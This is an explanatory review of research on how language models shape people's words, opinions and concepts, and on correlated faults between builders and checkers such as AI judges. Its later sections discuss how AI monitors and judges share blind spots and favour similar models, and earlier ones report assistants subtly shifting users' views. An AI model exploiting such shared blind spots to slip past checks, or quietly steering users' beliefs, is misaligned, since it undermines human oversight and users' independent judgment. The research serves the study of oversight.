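Unscripted speech can show whether people keep a model's words, because speakers can't paste in text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first had GPT models edit texts from before ChatGPT to find the words the models added most often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". They then counted such words in podcasts, and the study's current version covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They kept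 only conversations that a classifier, trained on human judgments of audio clips, rated as spontaneous.

A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release might have happened anyway, so they estimated what would have happened without the release. The method, called synthetic control, combines other words that the models do not favour:

expected share of episodes = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the shares of episodes that contain each comparison word, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that made the combination follow "delve" as closely as possible before the release. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three words later appear in 2%, 4% and 1.5% of episodes. The expected share for "delve" is then 2.5%. If it actually appears in 3.6%, that is 44% above the expected share. The researchers left out close synonyms such as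 "explore" because ChatGPT might have changed their use too.

In the period 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more often than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 rose and 8 fell. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found almost no average change. This is good evidence that the release caused the rise in those podcasts, though it can't show whether speakers learned the words from a chatbot, an article or one another. Speakers also used "delve" 32% more often than expected in education podcasts (p = 0.06) and 31% more often in business podcasts (p = 0.04), but only 9% more often in a general sample of podcasts and 7% less often in sports podcasts.

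Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts, after people had come to associate it with AI and newer models had begun to use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels. These results don't show that speakers' vocabularies narrowed, because words that the models avoid did not become rarer in speech, and speakers may have added "delve" while still using alternatives such as "explore".

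Yakura and colleagues tested individuals more directly in an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. The researchers randomly assigned which word the chatbot used, so the chatbot's word choice must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed the chatbot's pattern of word choice.

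Switching from "cup" to "mug" is weak evidence of a new concept. The speaker can still tell a teacup from a beer mug and may just have the other name in mind for the same object. Researchers could test the concept by showing people a series of drinking vessels that gradually changes from a teacup to a beer mug, and asking which ones are mugs, before and after the game. If people drew the line in a new place after the game, their concept would have changed; otherwise, only their choice of word would have.

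### Four ways a change could last

Lasting change may come from anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. Posts in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by a similar amount throughout. If the assistant had persuaded people one argument at a time, the lean would have grown. Participants also told Bhat and colleagues that they often judged a suggestion instead of forming their own sentence, which fits anchoring. But nobody has tested whether the first suggestion matters more than later ones. An experiment could test this by having the first suggestion favour one side and all the others favour the opposite side, then reversing the order for another group.

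People can also persuade themselves by writing. Someone who has just typed three arguments for standardized testing may find them easier to recall, or may conclude that they must believe what they wrote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments. This supports self-persuasion but isn't conclusive, since people may pay more attention to text that appears while they are writing. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions doesn't rule out self-persuasion, because the suggestions might still have influenced what they wrote.

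Telling participants after they had written their essays that the assistant was biased didn't undo its influence on their opinions. This favours the version of self-persuasion in which people remember the arguments they wrote over the one in which they infer their opinion from their essay. Learning of the bias should have made the essay a poorer guide to their opinion, but it wouldn't have made the arguments harder to remember. However, many participants may not have believed that the bias had affected them.

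Self-persuasion without a writing assistant can last for weeks. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people argued for either their own side or the opposite one, in writing or in a debate. Those who wrote for the opposite side changed more than those who wrote for their own, and the difference remained two to six weeks later. The quality of their arguments did not predict how much they changed. A person who accepts an assistant's sentences composes less of the argument themselves, so the effect of co-writing might fade sooner.

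Repeated exposure is best supported as an explanation for changes in vocabulary. The picture game repeated the chatbot's words over 12 rounds, and people kept using them for new pictures. Similarly, in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found that users' pronoun use gradually became more like the model's in 1,319 real conversations with GPT-4o. They didn't measure whether this continued after the conversations ended. Exposure could also explain the results for strategies and for five days of ChatGPT use, if those results hold up. It seems less likely to explain the shift in opinions, which appeared after a single short essay.

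The last possibility is that people who let a model think of ideas for them might get out of practice, become worse at it and fall back on the obvious ones, which would make them more alike. The creativity experiments give little support for this. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, students were about as creative as the control group after five days with ChatGPT.

In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 640 people tried to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". During practice, some had GPT-4o's answers, some had only hints, and some worked alone. In the unaided test, people who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had practised alone. If lost practice were the cause, people who had received answers should have done worst, because they had needed to do the least work, but they did not score significantly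 lower than those who had practised alone. Confusion or tiredness from reading the hints is a more likely explanation. A few minutes or days may be too short for anyone to lose a skill, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

### Testing categories directly

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing a category boundary. Participants saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad. After 150 judgments alone, they made 300 more with a biased AI trained for that task. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. Using the AI also made their judgments more biased than when they had worked alone.

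The change could mean that people had moved the line between happy and sad, or that they had learned which answer came up more often. Having them sort single faces a week later, without the AI, would help distinguish the two. The change was also in one direction, so it does not show that people disagreed less about which faces looked sad. And the AI was a specialized classifier, not a language model that people use for writing.

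*Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* describes another way psychologists study concepts. They represent a person's knowledge as a semantic network, in which each word is a point and links join words related in meaning. For one resident of the town, "street" might link to "traffic" and "parking", and for another to "neighbours" and "play". If an assistant makes people's concepts more alike, their networks should share more links, even when they write about different subjects.

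No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people's semantic networks before and after a period of using a language model. Nor does anyone seem to have made that comparison with questions like Marti and colleagues', such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Researchers could do this with existing materials by randomly assigning several hundred people to write for a month with an assistant, from a shared set of articles, or alone, then repeating the finch questions a week after the help ended. They would also need to ask each question twice in every session, because people contradict themselves about 12% of the time, and a group whose members only became more consistent could appear to agree more.

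## Users' concepts in chatbot logs as models are updated

In most experiments on lasting effects, the model stayed the same throughout. Real assistants change every few months, and developers train new versions partly on what users write and how they rate answers. If an assistant influences its users and the next version learns from those users, a small shift could grow with every version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population stuck with a confident false belief, an outcome they call lock-in. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and a year of chatbot logs.

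### A loop that counts evidence twice

Suppose a hundred residents of the town are trying to estimate how much trade the shops would lose if the main street closed. One tells the assistant the loss would be about 10%. The assistant is updated on her estimate and later gives her a figure near 10%, which she takes as independent confirmation. She sounds more certain in her next conversation, and this raises the assistant's confidence too, even though neither has any new information about the shops.

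The mathematical model has N agents, of which one is the AI and N − 1 are users. In each round, every user makes a new measurement of the unknown quantity, with some random error. Users don't talk to one another, but each of them exchanges beliefs with the AI:

user's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × total of the users' previous confidence

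λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a trust of 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. Each agent's estimate is an average of its sources, weighted by confidence.

Confidence that starts with the users comes back to each of them multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is 1 or less, and settle on a false value if it is more than 1. With 101 agents (N = 101), the product is 1 when both trust values, λ₁ and λ₂, are 0.1. The table shows what happens to one unit of confidence from each user when the product is below 1 and when it is above 1.

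| | Both trust values 0.09 | Both trust values 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the AI takes from 100 users | 9 | 11 |
| Amount each user gets back | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| After 10 trips round the loop | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| After 50 trips | 0.00003 | about 13,800 |

Below the threshold, recycled confidence fades and new measurements determine what people believe. Above it, recycled confidence grows by 21% on each trip around the loop, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per round. The earliest measurements have gone around the loop most often, so they dominate, and later ones hardly count.

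"False" here means only that the group never reaches exactly the right value. In the example with trust of 0.11, the equations imply that the final belief uses the equivalent of about 21 measurements from each of the hundred users. If the measurement errors are independent, as the model assumes, the group's error would typically be only 2% to 3% of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that the group can no longer change its mind. If a new bypass changed how people shop, the residents would be too sure of their old estimate to notice. Their estimate would also be less accurate from the start if they had all read the same mistaken newspaper report.

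### Where the loop could break

The result holds only if nobody corrects for the double counting. If the AI learned only from what users had found out for themselves, and not from what it had told them, confidence would grow no faster than evidence and lock-in would not occur at any level of trust. Real developers can't easily separate the two, and the ratings they train on may already reflect the model's influence. Users can't separate them either, since they don't know whose views an answer came from.

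A second assumption is that the AI adds up its users' confidence. In the paper's example, trust of just over 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold with a hundred users, and far less would be enough with millions. But Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If the AI treated all its users together as one source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then not occur with any number of users, as long as they trusted the AI no more than themselves. Training on text is arguably closer to this case, because next-word prediction mainly teaches a model how common each view is, and the model doesn't become a thousand times more certain of a view when a thousand people repeat it.

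People also check answers against the world. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a population that can copy an AI, which tracks the population's average. Easy copying left the population no better off in the long run, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The population did benefit when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after its answer failed. A resident who sees the shops doing well after a trial closure can do the same. Someone with a false belief about history or morality may never get such clear evidence that it is wrong.

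Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop in words, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarized all the opinions, and the 100 copies consulted it as an expert and updated their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, their views ended up close together near one end of the scale.

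These agents were copies of one model, had instructions about how far to trust the expert, and received no new evidence. Language models are also poor substitutes for people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models' initial beliefs differed significantly from people's in 10 of 12 comparisons, and that the best correlation between the two was 0.31. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can narrow opinions among language models, but it is weak evidence of how fast people's opinions would narrow.

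### Turning conversations into a tree of concepts

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to share the chats. The conversations cover about a year from spring 2023, during which the site switched to newer versions of both models.

A language model listed about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, separating the user's from the assistant's in each one. The researchers computed an embedding for each concept and grouped similar concepts into small clusters, then grouped those into larger ones, forming a single tree. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Most of the analysis uses these "value-laden" concepts.

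Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far up the tree you have to go before two concepts meet. Suppose a tree has eight concepts. Prayer, fasting, pilgrimage and hymns are on a branch for religion, and elections, taxes, parties and strikes are on a branch for politics. For each pair of concepts in a set of conversations, divide the size of the whole tree by the size of the smallest branch that contains both. Then

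lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of these ratios) / log(size of the tree)

| Pair | Smallest shared branch | Ratio | Diversity if every pair were like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer and elections | Whole tree (8) | 1 | 1 |
| Prayer and fasting | Religion (4) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prayer and prayer | One concept (1) | 8 | 0 |

If half the pairs cross between the branches and half stay within a branch, the average ratio is 1.5 and the diversity is 0.81. The measure places fasting closer to prayer than to taxes, which a simple count of different concepts would not do.

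The diversity score is also very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, a pair of identical concepts has a ratio of a million. If just one pair in a thousand is a repeat and the others are unrelated, the average ratio is about 1,000 and the diversity score falls from 1 to 0.5. A small group of people sending the same request could lower the score considerably. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated programs, because their openings matched those of many others. Putting these back strengthened the evidence for a decline.

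### Mixed results

If chatbots were narrowing people's concepts, diversity should have fallen over the year. For value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. The researchers considered whether people had moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts. The opposite trends make it hard to draw conclusions about how people think, since a person's idea of justice doesn't depend on which model they use.

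The researchers then tested whether the trend in diversity bent downwards on the days the site switched to a new version. Most other influences, such as the changing mix of users, should act gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. They found a significant downward bend at all three switches they could test. The paper describes these bends as drops, but a downward bend can also mean that diversity kept rising, but more slowly.

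The result was less consistent under other measures of diversity. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six versions of the analysis showed a significant downward bend, and one showed a slight upward bend (p = 0.06).

A change in who uses the site could also change the trend, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually. In all six versions of this analysis, diversity was lower after a switch than the user's other characteristics and the general trend would predict. Only two of the six estimates were significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.030. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, and the other three ranged from 0.35 to 0.98. Neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. Both also came from measures that sort concepts into the same list of topics, so together they provide little more evidence than one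 would.

### From what people ask to what they think

Even a clear fall in this kind of diversity could have several causes besides a change in people's concepts. People ask a chatbot about what they need that day. Someone who asks for help with a tax form every week may think about religion as much as ever, but their logs will contain only questions about taxes. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which used WildChat to look for false beliefs about chatbots, acknowledges that its findings are inferences from what users wrote, because the researchers could not observe users' beliefs directly.

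The new version might also change users' messages within a conversation. If it declined to discuss abortion, for example, users would send fewer follow-up questions about abortion, even if their views and categories hadn't changed. Analysing only the first message of each conversation would largely avoid this problem.

Some of the concepts may not have come from users. In an example from the extracting model's instructions, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The model was to list "reality shifting" and "government" as the user's explicit concepts, and "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality" as related ones. If the related concepts counted towards the user's diversity, part of the score would reflect the extracting model's associations. The model also translated every concept into English, which could merge categories that other languages keep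 apart. This could hide or exaggerate differences between people, but it wouldn't create a sudden bend by itself, since the same model processed the whole year.

The logs also can't show whether the full loop occurs, with models learning users' beliefs and passing them back. Newer versions had learned from more recent human data, but they differed from older ones in other ways too, and nobody compared them with a version trained without that data. A change in trend when the model was updated is therefore evidence only that the model affects what users write, which experiments had already shown. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the changes occurred.

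They suggest that a company with its own chatbot could run a randomized experiment, keeping half of its users on the old version for a few months and then giving both groups an unaided test such as the finch questions. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

### Later studies of chatbot logs

Two studies from May 2026 give a better picture of how users change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Users as a whole changed their behaviour about three times as much as individuals did. For example, people increasingly used Copilot to write text and research complex questions, mainly because new users had different habits. A trend can therefore appear in the logs as a whole even when hardly any individual user has changed.

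Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot's users with those in an extended version of WildChat. Qiu and colleagues describe their data as free of self-selection, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users were far from typical. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 3.5% for the same group on Copilot. Requests to generate text also rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations between early 2023 and August 2024. A shift from looking up facts to writing stories would change the concepts in the logs even if users' own concepts stayed the same.

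Over time, individuals used Copilot for 10% to 30% fewer purposes and subjects. But narrower use doesn't necessarily make them more alike, because one person might settle on recipes and another on contracts.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, such as "Can you" or "I want you to", in opening messages from 7,955 WildChat users. Most people settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, but they kept asking for new kinds of things. Different users' phrasing did not become more alike. The average distance between two users' phrasing stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive messages.

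They also looked at 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and concluded that a new model makes people explore again. The evidence for this is weaker. Messages sent just before the switch were more like each other than like those sent just after it, but this would also happen if people had simply replaced one fixed habit with another.

These results count against the idea that everyone gradually learns one way of talking to a chatbot, but they concern phrasing, and Copilot's categories of use are too broad to reveal a change in concepts. The models studied are also old. The extended WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson left out nearly a year of data from the end because automated requests dominated it. No published study seems to have measured the diversity of users' concepts in conversations with models from 2026.

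### Knowledge that nobody looks for

People's shared knowledge could also narrow without any false confidence, because common knowledge becomes easier to get. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models this with 25 simulated people who choose in each round whether to do full research, use an easier-to-use AI source or learn nothing. A bell-shaped curve with long tails represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the ends. Full research can return any point on the curve. The AI returns only points within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, so it leaves out more than two fifths of what there is to know.

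Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 findings. People are rewarded more when their findings bring that estimate closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it. They can't know that value in advance, so they judge each source by the rewards it has brought so far. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over and assumes that the public estimate is all there is to know.

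After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as full research, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. It was 0.22 when the AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. (The paper says that public knowledge is 3.2 times further from the truth in the last case, but these figures imply 4.4 times.)

The generations matter most, because without them public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stabilized. When they were included, each generation started from a narrower idea of what existed than the last. The town's archive might record that the council once closed the main street every market day, while an AI summary of the town's history leaves this out. The first residents to rely on the summary might know that the archive has more, but their children might not think to look there.

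In Peterson's simulation, people could largely prevent the collapse if they quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable. An AI that left out only very rare knowledge, more than two standard deviations from the mean, also did little harm. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly real people notice the change and how much real models leave out, and Peterson chose values for both instead of measuring them. Wright and colleagues found that chatbots cover a narrower range of claims than a web search, which supports the assumption that models leave knowledge out but doesn't provide a value for the simulation. Peterson gives a small example from two older models, each asked 100 times to list twenty languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian.

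In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) propose another route to the same result. When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. An AI agent that gives good advice about each person's situation removes the need for that work, so shared knowledge stops growing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but argues that the result depends on AI being unable to create general knowledge itself and on how much effort people give up, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Both papers support better ways of pooling what people find out.

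### People who don't want to sound like a machine

The models of lock-in and knowledge collapse leave out people's desire to be different. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, sees reasons for optimism in history. According to Liu, Acerbi points out that although globalization has reduced the number of languages, for example, new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. Liu attributes this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive, and says that a growing number now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

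Changes in word use are partly consistent with this. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in the abstracts of research papers after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as typical of AI. But the models had changed too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 such words in papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, eleven were more than twice as common as before ChatGPT, but by 2026 only six were. The study attributes the decline to newer models, arguing that writers avoiding AI's vocabulary would have dropped all the words. But writers can avoid only the words they know are typical of AI, so they may still have avoided some of them deliberately.

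The podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied are better evidence, because the speech in them doesn't pass through a model. In science and technology podcasts, speakers' use of "delve" fell below its expected level. Newer models using the word less would at most have returned speakers to that level.

Terms associated with AI have generally spread in research writing, even though some writers avoid them. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that most of 80 such terms became more common in one large publisher's articles between 2021 and 2025. The share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%.

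Also, people who want to be distinctive can avoid only the similarities they notice. "Delve" became a joke because it was easy to spot. But Marti and colleagues found that people are mostly unaware of how differently others sort animals or politicians. A resident who deletes "delve" from an essay about the main street may still count only motor vehicles as traffic.

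## Builders and checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose an AI system makes a fault in 10% of cases and the person checking it misses 10% of faults. Faults get through in 1% of cases (10% of 10%) only if the checker is no more likely to miss the faults this system tends to make than other faults. A checker can be independent of one builder in this sense but not of another. If working with a model makes people's concepts more like the model's, they could get worse at catching that model's faults while remaining just as good at catching faults from other sources. Software engineers tested the assumption of independence on human programmers long before language models existed.

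### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers used a similar method with pairs of programs in an Airbus flap control and in Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. N-version programming protects against faults only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

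For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write an anti-missile program that reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Once a program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

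Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But there were 1,255 tests on which at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed 97 times, and the same University of Virginia program also failed on 94 of those tests. The Virginia program failed on only 0.23% of all tests, so less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

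Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because in a preliminary analysis each one involved programs from both universities. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits.

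The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than any UCLA programs with a published failure rate. They also objected that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

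A NASA-led group that included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, then ran a similar experiment with 20 programs from four universities (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion as they had, which makes it hard to attribute the result to one group of students.

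Voting still reduces failures. Knight and Leveson's reply reports that groups of three of their programs failed on about 40 tests per million, compared with about 700 for the average single program. The programs' individual failure rates imply that, if failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 1 test per million. The gap between 40 and 1 matters most for software on which lives depend. US aviation rules in practice allow critical systems no more than one failure per billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

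### How hard cases let faults through

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee put this into a mathematical model in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to a builder and a checker, either of which may be a person or an AI system:

escape rate = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the builder makes a fault in a given case, and t is the chance that the checker misses that fault. E[b] and E[t] are their averages over all cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when b and t tend to be high in the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard:

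| Cases | Builder makes a fault (b) | Checker misses it (t) | Fault escapes (b × t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Hard | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0164 |

Multiplying the averages predicts that faults escape in 1% of cases, but the true rate is 1.64%. The covariance accounts for the other 0.64 percentage points. Ghanem calls the true rate divided by the predicted rate the coincident-failure ratio, which is 1.64 here. A ratio of 1 means independence. The ratio can be below 1. If the checker were best at the cases the builder found hard, with a miss rate of 0.18 on easy cases and 0.02 on hard ones, faults would escape in 0.36% of cases.

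To estimate the ratio, researchers can compare how often a checker misses the builder's own faults with how often it misses faults that someone else planted. In the example, the checker misses 16.4% of the builder's faults and 10% of faults planted evenly across the cases, so the ratio is 1.64. The ratio depends heavily on where the planted faults are. If they were all in easy cases, the checker would miss 2% of them and the ratio would be 8.2. If they were all in hard cases, the ratio would be 0.91, and the pair would seem to do better than an independent pair. Ghanem acknowledges that the ratio is only as reliable as the set of test faults.

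Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when the builder and checker are based on the same model or on similar training data. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw treats it as normal, so it may also tend to overlook it. The article presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new measurements.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They combined five agents with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

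That is 3.7 times the expected number, which seems better than the students' ratio of ten. But about 85 of the 115 expected come from chance overlaps with a single program that failed 10,469 times. Within each programming language, the ratio ranged from 17.5 to 155. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

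Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But the program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. So voting helped mostly by outvoting that one program. It couldn't correct the circle mistake in groups where at least two of the three programs had made it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

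Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means passing every test on every problem. A majority vote of five programs raised the average from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different programming languages helped a little, and varying the instructions, including asking for unconventional solutions, made hardly any difference. No combination of models beat the best single model.

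Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged.

Every model in these experiments was a builder. The results apply to a checker who writes a second version and compares the outputs, but they may not apply to one who reads someone else's work for faults, which is a different task.

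### Models that judge other models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key. To see how alike a judge and another model were, the researchers gave both the same questions in multiple-choice form and calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

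The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered more questions correctly on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). A judge without an answer key is likely to accept an answer it would have given itself, even if that answer is wrong.

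Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continued, AI checkers would become less independent as people relied on them more. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less in programming, perhaps because weaker models shared simple errors that stronger ones avoided. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither included the strongest current models. Goel and colleagues also assumed that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of the similarity may come from the questions.

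In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often 38 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, chose the same wrong answer. Most still shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average was 0.141 for the pairs of models whose answers to open questions were most alike in meaning, and 0.139 for the pairs whose answers were least alike. Similar answers to open questions, such as many models comparing time to a river, are therefore poor evidence that the models will miss the same faults.

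A different comparison of the same open answers did predict shared errors. It measures how much smaller two models' texts become when a program compresses them together, which depends on how many sequences of characters they share. The most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. The relationship was weak, but choosing models whose texts differ in this way might make a check more independent.

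Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme errors counted for less, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. But models can make similar errors for reasons other than missing the same knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on a single model.

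Zietsman (2026) planted faults in short programs and asked AI reviewers to find them. Claude found all five textbook errors every time. Zietsman then tested four reviewers, based on models from three companies, on five faults that broke professional rules. One program let a code for the external cause of an injury serve as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. All four reviewers missed this in all 20 attempts. Another program swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught the swap, and it did so every time. Five faults chosen to be obscure can't show how often models lack the knowledge they need. But the results suggest that a varied panel can make up for what one model doesn't know, if at least one member knows the rule.

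### The argument from narrower concepts to missed faults

None of these experiments involved people whose thinking a model had changed. Human oversight means that people check an AI system's work or conduct and can correct or stop it. The argument that homogenization weakens human oversight has five premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Premise | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers think through the model | Good evidence that people use models for such work, but little on how much of their thinking depends on them |
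| This narrows their concepts | Almost none |
| It narrows them towards the model's blind spots | None; the nearest test found no clear effect |
| Faults therefore escape | Good for programs and AI judges, none for people whose concepts have changed |
| No other check makes up for it | Mixed, and partly against the premise |

People use models to check work, as the apparently AI-generated paper reviews in Abdulhai and colleagues' study suggest. There is much less evidence about how this affects the reviewers' own categories, because tests of people working without AI have mostly measured opinions, ideas and vocabulary.

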